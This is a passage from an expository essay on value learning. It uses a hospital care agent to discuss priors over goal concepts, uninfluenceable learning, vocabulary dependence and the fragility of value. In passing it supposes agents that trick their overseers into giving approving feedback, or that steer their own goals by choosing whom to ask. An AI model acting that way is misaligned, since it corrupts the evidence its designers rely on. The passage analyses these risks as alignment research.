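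The same guide contrasts this with learning by reward. If an owner often says "friendly", a reward learner may acquire the goal of hearing the word. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden, so tricking the owner into saying it only makes the evidence less reliable. Petersen objects that the approach postpones much of the problem, since designers must now specify a criterion that they control and that a machine can compute.

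Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, provide a test of whether a learning process has a target outside the agent. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each action, and a history *h* is a complete record of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if designers can assign each environment its own distribution over reward functions *R*, the counterparts of our variants, such that

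$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

What the agent does and sees then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. If the parents are certain to agree, the process passes the test, because the answer exists before the child asks. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process fails. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certain, so the probability of banking in that environment must be 1. But asking the father rules banking out, so the same probability must also be 0, which is a contradiction. Checking averages would not reveal the fault, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. If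 the child knows that the parents disagree, it chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

Designers can ask themselves the same question before writing any code. If the day nurse would say that good care requires consent and the night nurse would say that it doesn't, which variant is correct? "The one in the brief" and "v4 with probability 0.7" are both acceptable answers. But if the answer depends on which nurse the agent asks, there is no target. Dewey's earlier definition does not rule this out, because it makes the probability of each utility function depend on the agent's interaction history, as a passage quoted in *value learning* shows. Bostrom's formula is safer only if the criterion ignores what the agent does, since a possible world includes the agent's own actions.

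### Uncertainty that no observation could resolve

A target that exists but leaves no trace is useless to the agent. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of a fair quantum coin that someone flips inside a sealed box and then destroys with explosives. The agent's utility function is *U*₁ if the coin landed heads and *U*₂ if it landed tails. There is a fact about how the coin landed, but an agent that thinks it can never find out will act as if it had the single, certain utility function

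$$0.5 \cdot U_1 + 0.5 \cdot U_2$$

Expected utility is a weighted sum, so if no evidence can change the weights on the variants, they are indistinguishable from part of the utility function. But the evidence doesn't have to make the agent certain. Arbital also describes an agent that values cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he didn't. The agent will never be completely sure whether Oswald did it, but it has a reason to study the history.

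If no evidence could bear on what the hospital meant, the care agent's original prior would become a fixed scale of values. A symptom-free, alert and willing patient would be worth 1, and the same patient treated without agreement 0.9. A sedated, symptom-free patient would be worth 0.2, as would one who was awake and in pain. The agent would gain only 0.1 by obtaining a patient's agreement, and nothing by asking the hospital whether agreement mattered.

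Designers can check for this by naming, for each pair of variants, an observation that is more likely under one than under the other. For v0 and v4, that could be the hospital's answer to a question about consent. If no observation distinguishes a pair, the designers should choose between the two concepts themselves or choose the mixture deliberately.

### Whether an agent can learn a final goal

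Petersen considers an argument that no agent could learn its final goal, meaning a goal it seeks for its own sake. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to value its queen more than its knights after a few hours of playing chess against itself. It could learn this because it had winning as a standard for valuing its pieces, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. But it has no further standard for judging whether winning is the right goal.

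The argument starts from the premise that learning requires feedback about error. A cosmic ray that happened to improve someone's brain, for example, would not have taught that person anything. Error is a gap between how things are and how they should be, so to correct a goal, an agent needs a standard that the goal can fall short of. But if the agent changes the goal to meet that standard, the standard was already its final goal, and the supposed final goal was only a means to it. Petersen traces arguments of this kind to Aristotle and Hume.

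Bostrom grants that the value learner's final goal never changes, and replies that learning changes only its beliefs about that goal. The care agent's final goal would be to achieve what the hospital meant, and v0 to v4 would be competing beliefs about what that is. This answers the argument, but the agent still could not correct the criterion itself. If the designers wrote "whatever the nurse on duty approves of" when they should have written "what the hospital meant", the agent would see no error, and no observation could lead it to replace the first with the second.

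Petersen is willing to call Bostrom's process learning, and compares it to *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning fills in ends that are too abstract to act on. On this view, Ebenezer Scrooge might have wanted happiness throughout *A Christmas Carol* and only changed his mind about what it consisted of. But an abstract final goal still needs the right content, and Petersen proposes to build it from many simple goals. He calls the result a "miktotelic" agent (from the Greek for blended goals). An agent meant to pursue human happiness might receive rewards for smiles, laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports of happiness and the absence of coercion, with constraints on how these trade off. Tiny artificial smiles would satisfy only one of these rewards. An agent that tried to make all of them cohere might eventually infer that a single phenomenon lay behind them.

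The way simple goals are combined can change which option is better. Petersen's example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines scores of 7, 8 and 4 for Harvard on research, comfort and culture, and 5, 6 and 9 for Columbia. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because one combination really is better for them and they don't know which, but their agonising shows only that they believe one is better.

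Under this proposal, the correct variant for the care agent would be the one that best fitted its other goals. An agent with a basic aversion to coercion might settle on v4 without asking anyone. Petersen accepts that coherence would then be the fixed, unlearnable goal. He also admits that nobody knows which simple goals, in what mixture, would yield a friendly complex one (the "recipe problem"), and that with a superintelligence there would probably be no chance to correct a first error. Designers who want the agent to do what the hospital meant can also object that two agents with different starting mixtures could each reach perfect coherence around different concepts, and neither would be mistaken by its own standard.

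### Four candidates for the target

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes semantics, which concerns what expressions mean, from *metasemantics*, which concerns what gives them those meanings. A prior over variants is a set of guesses about semantics, whereas choosing a target is a decision about metasemantics. The main candidate targets differ in what would make v4 correct and in what would count as evidence for it.

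| Target | v4 is correct if | Evidence | Where the target gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | the hospital meant to require agreement | the brief, its drafts, answers to questions | cases the designers never considered |
| Community usage | speakers deny that patients treated against their will are "well cared for" | recorded speech, surveys | speakers who disagree |
| Natural kind | agreement belongs to the underlying condition that clear cases share | medical and psychological research | clear cases with nothing deep in common |
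| Ideal reflection | people would require agreement after thinking it through fully | arguments, considered judgements, independent agreement | careful thinkers who reach different views |

*Designers' intention* is the easiest target to investigate, because the designers can answer questions. They should still specify whose intention counts, and at what time. If the hospital introduces a consent rule next year, an agent targeting the original intention should treat the rule as at most weak evidence of that intention, while an agent targeting the current intention should treat it as a change in the target. Knowing the intention is also not enough to make an agent act on it. Soares points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and not automatically as intended. The intention therefore has to appear in the value criterion itself.

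*Community usage* makes the correct concept depend on how people in general apply the phrase. It provides far more data than one hospital can, and it protects patients from a hospital with an eccentric idea of good care. But people can commonly misapply the phrase, and their usage may not pick out a single concept. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) states that even the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning among the people who work on it.

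The idea of a *natural kind* as target comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that some words refer to a kind in the world that speakers may describe wrongly. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that people on Earth who said "water" in 1750 meant H₂O, even though nobody could then have told the two liquids apart. Kripke argued that a word can get its reference from an initial naming and keep it as speakers pass the word on, even if the descriptions they associate with it are false. On both views, as with Yudkowsky's external referent, speakers can be wrong about the thing their word refers to. The hospital could point to fifty patients who had clearly received good care, and the agent would look for the condition underlying their cases, even if that condition had nothing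 to do with being symptom-free or alert.

But "well cared for" may not have a hidden nature as water does. The fifty patients may have nothing in common except that people approve of how the staff treated them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) discusses "thick" terms such as "generous", which both describe and evaluate behaviour, and "well cared for" seems to be one. Research could refine the description without changing the evaluation. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a version of Putnam's story in which people on Moral Twin Earth use "good" to guide action much as we do, but a different natural property governs their use of the word. Most readers feel that we would disagree with them about what is good. If "good" worked like "water", we would not be disagreeing, because we and they would be talking about different things.

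Theories that tie meaning to surroundings may also apply to the agent's own symbols. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention a view, which one of them defends elsewhere, that the environment partly constitutes the content of an AI's goals. If so, the same program could have different goals in two hospitals. Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. Its brain state could be about a fly, food or any dark moving spot, and the frog has made a mistake only if the state is about a fly or food. Following Daniel Dennett, Petersen thinks that richer senses and more flexible behaviour narrow down the content. An agent whose only contact with good care is a nurse's "yes" is in the frog's position, because its symbol corresponds to the "yes" at least as well as to the care.

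*Ideal reflection* makes a variant correct if people would endorse it after considering all the relevant facts and arguments. Petersen recommends wide reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other until they agree. Unlike intention, this target can correct a hospital that meant something cruel. It may give no single answer, as when Armstrong's hundred simulations disagreed. But *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truth to a mathematical theorem, which a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all prove with the same result. If that is right, nobody's intentions or habits can affect the target. This depends on moral realism, however, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes even the right combination of realism and two related doctrines as highly contested among philosophers.

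The same evidence can have different effects under different targets. Suppose an agent is evenly split between v0 and v1, and a survey finds that most people call sedated, pain-free patients "well cared for". If the target is community usage, the result might have a likelihood of 0.9 under v1 and 0.1 under v0, which raises the probability of v1 to 0.9. If the target is the hospital's intention, likelihoods of 0.55 and 0.45 may be more reasonable, and the probability of v1 rises only to 0.55. If the target is ideal reflection, that reflection might overturn the opinions the survey found.

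Putting a prior over the targets as well does not avoid the choice between them. If the agent gives a probability of 0.4 to community usage being the right target, something must still make that target the right one, which raises Petersen's regress again. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes Bostrom's description of a similar approach. The AI tries to do what is morally right, but if it judges it sufficiently probable that there are no suitable truths about moral rightness, it turns to what humanity would want on reflection or shuts down. This works because the designers chose the order and the condition for switching. The most defensible arrangement is to put the designers' intention first and let the designers say when to defer to usage, research or reflection. The agent can then be uncertain about which kind of deference the designers intended, a question they can answer.

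Some value terms may have no single correct meaning until somebody chooses one. Cappelen and colleagues treat disputes over whether "existential risk" includes a future of permanently low welfare as disputes about which precise meaning would be most useful, rather than which is correct. If "well cared for" is like that, the hospital should compare the variants by what they do for patients and choose one. A probability could still represent the agent's guess about which one the hospital will choose.

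### Learning about one's values or changing them

An agent may also examine its own values, with no outside author to ask. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people learn about their values much as they learn about other things. For example, people say they thought they wanted something, tried it and found they didn't, which sounds like correcting a false belief. On this account, feelings of reward are evidence about our values, not the values themselves.

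Their example is a person who enjoys a first taste of escamoles and so raises their estimate of the dish. The person then hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers the estimate. Later the person reflects that humans may have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would produce the disgust whatever they valued. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Suppose the prior probability of really disvaluing the dish is 0.2, the probability of having the built-in aversion is 0.5, the two are independent, and either is enough to cause disgust. Feeling disgust raises the probability of disvaluing the dish to 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Learning that the aversion is present returns it to 0.2.

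Critics reply that this describes change as if it were discovery. One argues that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about their values. When a teenager outgrows an ideal, their ideals have changed, and the new ones were not there all along. Another critic doubts that anything could determine which feelings are errors. Some people would gladly enter a machine that gave them perfect experiences, while others are horrified at the thought. Either reaction could be a true value or a malfunction, and the two groups could agree on all the evidence and still not settle which.

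Wentworth compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. The apple exists only on the screen, but a viewer can still predict that a spot on it will remain. If half the screen goes blue, the viewer will reasonably blame the television. The critic answers that without a real apple, nothing makes "the signal failed" more correct than "the apple turned half blue". Wentworth accepts that some of the uncertainty could remain even after all possible data, as with "extinct". By Arbital's standard, that part is a fixed mixture rather than uncertainty.

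Wentworth and Lorell claim only that the brain reasons as though its values exist, not that they do. A Bayesian program built to believe it lives in the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation, would interpret a webcam feed as information about "gliders", which are patterns that move across the grid. It could follow Bayes' rule perfectly even if no gliders existed. Similarly, a care agent's orderly updates are no evidence that "well cared for" refers to anything.

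The test with the two parents helps separate learning from changing. If an agent would end up with the same values whichever experiences it chose to have first, the result may depend on something that was already there. If it would develop a lifelong love of whichever it tried first, opera or football, it has partly chosen its values by choosing what to try first. Armstrong (2015) adds that an agent already has values while learning new ones, which can affect how willing it is to learn them.

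A position between the two sides is that the agent's target could be whatever values its approved ways of changing would lead to. People have preferences about how their values change, and many who welcome a change that comes from reflection would reject the same change if it came from mind control. If the approved ways all lead to the same values, an agent that follows them is learning about its values much as it would learn what is in an envelope. If they lead to different values, the agent needs a rule for choosing among them, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply one.

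## Building the set of variants and the prior

If the target is the hospital's intention, the designers still need a list of candidate concepts and a probability for each. So far both have been arbitrary. A general method needs a grammar that specifies which definitions are possible, operators that change one definition into another, and a rule that converts the number of changes into a probability.

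### Grammar, operators and penalty

A *grammar* is a set of rules for building expressions out of smaller ones. Two rules are enough for the care agent. A concept is either a single condition or two concepts joined by "and" or "or", and a condition is S (symptom-free), A (alert) or C (has agreed to the treatment). Every definition built this way is a tree. The tree for v0 has "and" at the top, with S and A on the branches below.

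Each mutation operator changes one part of the tree.

| Operator | Change to the tree | Results when applied to v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Removes a condition and the connective that joined it | S (v1); A (v2) |
| Change connective | Turns "and" into "or", or the reverse | S or A (v3) |
| Add | Joins a new condition to the whole with "and" | S and A and C (v4) |
| Replace | Puts a different condition in place of an existing one | A and C; S and C |

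The *edit distance* *d*(*v*) is the smallest number of mutations that turn v0 into *v*. If each edit multiplies a concept's weight by a factor *r* between 0 and 1, the prior is

$$P(v) = \frac{r^{\,d(v)}}{\sum_u r^{\,d(u)}}$$

where *u* ranges over all the concepts on the list. With *r* = 1/4, v0 has weight 1 and the four rivals have weight 1/4 each. The weights add up to 2, so v0 gets a probability of 1/2 and v1 to v4 get 1/8 each. (A factor of 1/6 would give the earlier 0.6 and 0.1.)

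The factor determines how much evidence it takes to move the agent away from its current concept. With a factor of 1/4, v4 overtakes v0 once the evidence favours v4 by more than 4 to 1. One remark from a nurse who is right nine times in ten is enough, if the remark concerns a patient on whom v0 and v4 disagree.

The original list was incomplete by these rules. The replace operator produces two more concepts, and one of them, "S and C", is a serious candidate because it allows a patient to choose sedation. Including both lowers the prior probability of v0 to 0.4 and gives each of the six other variants 0.1, even though nobody has learned anything about the hospital.

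The effect grows with the vocabulary. With *n* conditions available, the same operators produce 3 + 3(*n* − 2) concepts one edit away from v0. If the hospital's records contain 100 conditions, there are 297 such concepts, and v0's prior probability falls to about 1.3 per cent. Allowing more edits lowers it further. If the number of concepts at distance *k* grows like *b*ᵏ, the weights have a finite sum only when *r* is below 1/*b*.

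A designer can avoid this by first dividing the probability by distance, with 1/2 for v0, 1/4 for all the one-edit concepts together, 1/8 for all the two-edit concepts, and so on. Then v0 keeps a probability of 1/2 however large the vocabulary is, but with 297 rivals v4 gets less than 0.1%. Under either rule, the probability that good care requires agreement depends on how many unrelated conditions the records contain. Before choosing *r*, designers should therefore limit the vocabulary to conditions that could plausibly matter to good care.

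### The Rational Rules model

The closest worked-out model comes from psychology. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models how people learn a category from a few labelled examples. In its *Rational Rules* model, a grammar generates the hypotheses, which are logical formulas, and also supplies the prior over them.

Each formula is a definition structured like a dictionary entry. It lists alternative senses, and each sense lists conditions that must all hold. The grammar generates a definition through a series of choices about whether to add another sense, whether to add another condition to a sense, which feature the condition is about, and whether that feature must be present or absent. The probability of the definition is the product of the probabilities of these choices. Any particular values for these probabilities would be ad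 hoc, so the model averages over all possible values with equal weight.

Longer definitions require more choices, so they have lower priors. In a language with four features, a definition with two senses of two conditions each has a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. For a definition with a single condition, the paper gives 1.7 × 10⁻³, although the factors it lists (1/6, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2) multiply to about 3.5 × 10⁻³. Reusing a feature also raises the prior. If the two-sense definition mentions one feature twice instead of using four different ones, its prior is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

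The same formula can be applied to the care agent's three features. The single condition S gets

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{216}$$

where the factors are for having one sense, having one condition, choosing S from three features, and requiring it to be present. For "S and A" the corresponding product is 1/6 · 1/12 · 1/12 · 1/4, or 1/3456. Rescaling the five results to add up to one gives a very different prior from the edit-distance prior.

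| Concept | Edit-distance prior (*r* = 1/4) | Rational Rules prior |
|---|---|---|
| v0: S and A | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| v1: S | 0.125 | 0.481 |
| v2: A | 0.125 | 0.481 |
| v3: S or A | 0.125 | 0.006 |
| v4: S and A and C | 0.125 | 0.002 |

The Rational Rules prior penalises a definition's length, whereas the edit-distance prior penalises its distance from v0. Length is a reasonable substitute for a learner who has only a few examples of a new word, and so has no v0 to measure from. The care agent already has a written definition, v0. If it used the Rational Rules prior, it would start by giving v0 very little probability and v1 nearly half.

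The model also allows for mistaken examples by assuming that any example may be an outlier with probability *e*⁻ᵇ. Each example that a formula gets wrong therefore multiplies the formula's weight by *e*⁻ᵇ. In one set of nine labelled objects, a one-condition rule gets two objects wrong and the two-sense definition gets none wrong. With *b* = 1, two one-condition rules have the highest posterior, at 0.234 each. With *b* = 6, outliers are rare and the two-sense definition has the highest posterior, but it is only 0.059.

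In an experiment by Goodman and colleagues with seven features and randomly chosen training examples, participants relied mostly on rules with one or two features, much as the model predicts. When the researchers grouped the answers by predicted probability, the predictions were highly correlated with how often people said "yes" (R² = 0.97). This is some evidence for the prior if the target is community usage and people learned "well cared for" from examples, but weak evidence if the target is a definition that a hospital committee drafted over several meetings.

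### Mutation as a search method

The Rational Rules model uses mutation too, but only to find good formulas. There are infinitely many formulas, so the researchers sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which moves at random from one formula to another and records how long it spends at each. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a point in the current formula's tree at random.
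2. Remove everything below that point.
3. Regrow the missing part by making random choices from the grammar.
4. Accept or reject the new formula with a probability that depends on both formulas.

The acceptance probability in step 4 combines the ratio of the two formulas' likelihoods, the ratio of their priors, and a correction for how likely the regrowing procedure is to turn each formula into the other. Because of this correction, the procedure affects how fast the algorithm reaches the posterior but not the posterior itself. The starting formula doesn't affect the long-run result either, because the algorithm can always pick the top of the tree and regrow the whole formula. Most of the reported results are averages over five runs of 30,000 steps each.

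Without the correction, the search itself acts as an unintended prior. Suppose a program starts at v0, moves to one of v1 to v4 at random, moves back to v0, and repeats this forever. It will spend half its time at v0 and an eighth at each rival. The edit-distance prior happens to give the same figures, but here they reflect only the fact that v0 has four neighbours on the list while each rival has one. With the correction and a prior that treated all five concepts as equally probable, the program would spend a fifth of its time at each.

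Stopping the search early has a similar effect. An agent that can make only twenty proposals starting from v0 will mostly have considered concepts close to v0, whatever its stated prior. Designers can test for this by running the search twice with the same evidence, once from v0 and once from a distant concept such as "C". If the two runs give different probabilities, the starting point is still influencing the result.

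The edit-distance prior is a much stronger commitment than a search by mutation, because it assumes that concepts close to v0 are more likely to be what the hospital meant. That assumption needs a defence.

### The case for the prior

Priors over formulas are usually defended on grounds of simplicity. A short definition makes fewer arbitrary choices, and Feldman found in 2000 that the number of conditions in a concept's shortest definition predicts how hard people find it to learn. But the *complexity of value* thesis holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning no short program can describe them. If so, the shortest definitions of good care are likely to be wrong.

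How short a description is also depends on the language it is written in. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, but they note that the choice of universal Turing machine (in effect, a programming language) can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small. A standard theorem shows that changing the language changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be thousands of symbols, and v0 to v4 differ by only a few.

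Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, face the same difficulty with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build structures out of blocks. They argue that any distribution over game worlds that can be written in twelve or fewer symbols of Python would almost certainly contain nothing a player wants, because describing a park or a fine building takes more symbols. Someone could construct a language in which the best possible world has the shortest description, but they call such languages pathological. They leave open why simple states in common languages are unlikely to be desirable.

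A better defence of the edit-distance prior is that v0 is itself evidence. The hospital's committee chose it with care, and people who try to write down what they mean usually come close. Each edit then represents a slip, such as forgetting a condition, including an unnecessary one, or writing "and" instead of "or". The factor *r* is the weight given to one slip relative to none, which designers can estimate.

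Suppose the hospital reviews 100 of its old policy definitions. It finds that 50 were never corrected, while later corrections added a condition to 40, dropped one from 6 and changed a connective in 4. If C is the only condition anyone could have forgotten, the prior should be 0.5 on v0, 0.4 on v4, 0.03 each on v1 and v2, and 0.04 on v3. The single factor of 1/4 gave the right figure for v0 in this case but badly underestimated v4. The hospital would have to exclude amendments that reflected a change of policy, since they aren't evidence that the original wording failed to express what the committee meant at the time.

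Mutation is a practical way to propose concepts because a program can list every concept within two edits of v0 in a fraction of a second, and staff can read a short list and strike out the absurd entries. But this convenience is not evidence of how probable the concepts are.

### Dependence on the vocabulary

Suppose the agent's programmers had used A and Q as the basic conditions, where Q means "S if and only if A". Q is true of patients who are both symptom-free and alert and of patients who are neither. "Q and A" has the same extension as v0, since an alert patient who satisfies Q must also be symptom-free. But a single edit, dropping A, now gives Q, which nobody would propose as a definition of good care because it applies to a patient who has symptoms and is not alert.

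The change affects what the agent does. With Q and A as the basic conditions, the four rivals are Q, A, "Q or A" and "Q and A and C", and the factor of 1/4 again gives each a probability of 1/8. The table shows the probability that "well cared for" applies to each patient under the two vocabularies, assuming every patient has agreed to treatment.

| Patient | Conditions S and A | Conditions Q and A |
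|---|---|---|
| No symptoms, alert | 1 | 1 |
| No symptoms, sedated | 1/4 | 0 |
| In pain, alert | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| In pain, drowsy | 0 | 1/4 |

If a sedative is the only treatment for a drowsy patient in pain, the first agent gives it and the second withholds it. Both agents started with the same concept, used the same operators and penalty, and received the same evidence.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the classic version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Let "grue" apply to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. The date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to prefer "green", because "green" can be defined with a date too. If "bleen" is defined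 like "grue" but with the two colours swapped, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Similarly, Q looks like a compound to someone who starts with S and A, but someone who starts with Q and A would define S as the compound "Q if and only if A".

The care agent has a harder time finding out whether it is wrong than the person predicting emeralds, who can test "grue" by looking at a single emerald after the date passes. The agent could keep Q for years, because it finds out that Q is wrong only if somebody comments on a drowsy patient in pain.

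An agent's history can change its vocabulary too. Goodman and colleagues suggest adding each concept a learner acquires to the stock of basic conditions, so that someone who knows that "daxes" are red squares can easily learn that a "blicket" is a fuzzy dax. This is plausible as psychology, but it means that two copies of the care agent could have different priors for "well cared for" if they learned the same concepts in a different order.

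One way to avoid the dependence on vocabulary is to ignore definitions and count the kinds of patient on which a concept differs from v0. The eight kinds are the same whether the agent describes them with S or Q. If each difference multiplies a concept's weight by 1/4, the prior over all 256 extensions is the same in both vocabularies. But under this prior each kind has an independent one-in-five chance of being classified differently from v0, so the agent can't generalise. It would learn nothing about patients who are awake and in pain from a nurse's remark about a sedated patient. With the original five variants, the remark lowered the probability of v3 and so made it less likely that "well cared for" applied to a patient in pain. An agent can apply what it learns about one kind of patient to another only if its prior treats some groupings as more probable than others, and a vocabulary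 is one way to specify which groupings those are.

### Reasons for preferring one vocabulary

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have a long record of using it successfully to make predictions. "Alert" and "symptom-free" are likewise entrenched in nursing, and there is no word for Q. This answer suits a question about what a hospital meant better than one about the nature of emeralds, because people usually mean things that their language has words for. When the agent is trying to infer what the designers intended, it should use the hospital's own vocabulary. The prior's dependence on vocabulary is then partly a dependence on evidence about what they meant.

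Designers who use the hospital's words may find that its policy has a single word, such as "comfortable", for both conditions of v0. They then have to ask staff to explain the word, and different staff may split it into different conditions.

David Lewis gave a more ambitious answer in the 1980s. He held that some properties are perfectly *natural*, in that sharing them makes things genuinely alike, and that other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. He also held that more natural properties are, other things being equal, better candidates for what our words mean. This favours S and A over Q if the shortest definition of Q has to use both. But Lewis's perfectly natural properties belong to fundamental physics, and nobody can define "alert" in terms of mass and charge. The ranking might also be wrong for a hospital. "Has a pulse"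 probably has a shorter physical definition than "has agreed to the treatment", so a prior based on naturalness could lead the agent to favour bodily conditions over social ones.

Others argue that the environment determines which concepts are useful. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on the work of Wentworth and Lorell, sums this up as "you don't get to choose the ontology". To predict its surroundings well, an agent has to compress its observations, and some ways of compressing them work much better than others. Roughly, Wentworth and Lorell define a *natural latent* as a hidden variable that accounts for what the parts of a system have in common and that an observer can work out from any of several parts. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. According to the essay, different minds that observe the same environment should converge on the same natural latents.

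This gives a reason to prefer A to Q. An alert patient opens their eyes, answers questions and follows a moving finger, and any of these signs is good evidence for the others. Q does not connect signs in this way. If half the patients are alert and half are symptom-free, independently of each other, learning that Q holds of a patient gives no information about whether they will answer a question. A designer could run this test on ward data before letting the agent mutate anything.

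The essay also points out that latents depend on the environment. Suppose every effective painkiller on the ward is also a strong sedative. Patients who have had one are symptom-free and not alert, and the rest are in pain and alert. A single variable, "has had the drug", then predicts both S and A, so the agent has no reason to represent them separately. Consent presents another difficulty because it appears in hospital records only as a signature. An agent that compresses these records may learn the concept "has signed the form", which also covers a patient whom a doctor pressured into signing.

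The essay also leaves open how minds divide their concepts into separate properties, or *factorisation*, which is the question that matters most for mutation. In its example, an orange could be classed as a kind of ball or a kind of fruit. Some divisions may fit reality much better than others, or each mind may improvise, and not much is known about which. The drop operator removes one condition at a time, so its variants depend on how the concept is divided. Until the question is settled, designers can generate the variants under two or three reasonable vocabularies and compare the resulting decisions, or keep several priors instead of choosing one.

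### Small edits with large effects

The edit-distance prior concentrates probability on concepts close to v0, but mistaking one of these concepts for another may still have serious consequences. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *complexity of value* compares losing a small part of our values to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to the friend. A future that respected all our values except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience for ever.

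Cross and colleagues turned this into a theorem. In their simplest model, a human and an agent each give every state of the world a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only that they disagree on at most a certain fraction of states. The agent's values count as catastrophic if sufficiently powerful optimisation for them must drive human value to its minimum. If humans give no state a value of 1, catastrophic values can pass the training test when even one wrong state is allowed. The paper's example is a railway junction where two switches allow four settings, which humans value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The agent values the first three settings as humans do, but gives 1 to the last, in which the trains crash.

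For the care agent, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much goes wrong. If the grammar includes "not", as the Rational Rules grammar in effect does, every concept in the table below is one edit away from v0.

| Concept | Kinds of patient (out of 8) on which it differs from v0 | If v0 is correct, an agent maximising this concept |
|---|---|---|
| S and A and C | 1 | always succeeds, but refuses some good options |
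| S | 2 | fails if sedation is easier |
| S or A | 4 | fails if it leaves patients in pain or sedates them |
| S and not A | 4 | always fails |

If the conditions come in degrees, an agent can also get every condition right and still weight them wrongly. In another of the models, the agent cares about the same attributes as humans but trades them off differently. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Similarly, a care agent could want patients to be both comfortable and alert and still sedate everyone, because it gave too much weight to comfort. None of the four mutation operators changes a weight, so designers who use graded conditions need a fifth operator that does, or their list will leave out this error.

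Critics reply that the fragility thesis depends on how one measures a small change. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile in their initial definition but fairly robust once spelled out as a utility function. Suppose *U* is the correct utility function and *W* is an irrelevant one that always lies between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises *U* + *W* loses at most one unit of *U* compared with one that maximises *U* alone, which is harmless if one unit is trivial. Deleting one word from a definition, however, can do a great deal of damage. This supports the critics' claim about utility functions, but it counts against a prior based on edits, because the edits are made to the definition.

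A reply to that essay correctly adds that things can be plentiful without anyone maximising them, as carbon dioxide is in the modern world. An agent acting on v1 might leave most patients alert simply because the cheapest painkiller didn't affect alertness, but the hospital would then be relying on that drug remaining the cheapest.

Cross and colleagues report that Neth (2026) criticised an earlier model for considering only agents that ignore some attributes completely, when an agent might instead have a simplified version of human values that is sensitive to all of them. The restaurant model partly addresses this criticism. The paper acknowledges a more serious limitation: its theorems show only that catastrophic values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The proof for continuous worlds uses an artificial example with a thin spike of high value at the worst possible state.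 Estimating how likely catastrophe is would require a prior over the values an agent could end up with, and the estimate would depend on the choice of Turing machine. The fragility theorems therefore can't show that a prior over variants is dangerous unless we also assume a prior over those values.

The prior should record how likely the hospital was to mean each variant, judged from the evidence. The harm of treating people against their will belongs in the calculation of what to do, and it doesn't justify raising the probability of v4 in response to fragility. Designers do have good reason to choose which concepts to list according to the stakes. A concept missing from the list has probability zero, and no evidence can change that unless the agent reserves some probability for unlisted concepts.

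### Whose uncertainty the prior states

The probability of 1/8 for v4 could describe the agent's belief or its designer's. Researchers commonly treat such a prior as the agent's initial belief. Marklund and colleagues treat it as the designer's because they want to evaluate agents. A prior installed in the agent is part of what they are evaluating, so using it to judge the agent would be circular. For example, an agent certain of v1 would be right, judged by its own prior, to sedate the whole ward.

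They call the designer's doubt about the goal *specification uncertainty*. They assume that a designer with enough time could write out their own preferences as a computer program. The designer does not know in advance which program that will be, and this uncertainty induces a probability distribution over goals. They measure the performance of a way of designing agents by its expected value to the designer under that distribution.

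Suppose the hospital agent has the edit-distance prior with a factor of 1/4, while the designers believe the figures from the review of old policies, which put 0.4 on v4. The agent considers treating 100 patients without asking for their agreement, who would all end up symptom-free and alert. By its own prior, the agent should expect 87.5 of them to be well cared for, since only v4 excludes them. The designers should expect 60. If the designers test the agent by its own expected score, they will never notice the difference.

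The designers can reduce their uncertainty by thinking harder about what they want, but this reduces the agent's uncertainty only if someone tells it the result. A prior that matched the designers' doubts when they set it may therefore become out of date. The assumption that enough time would settle the question fails where "well cared for" is vague, because then there is no program for the designers to discover.

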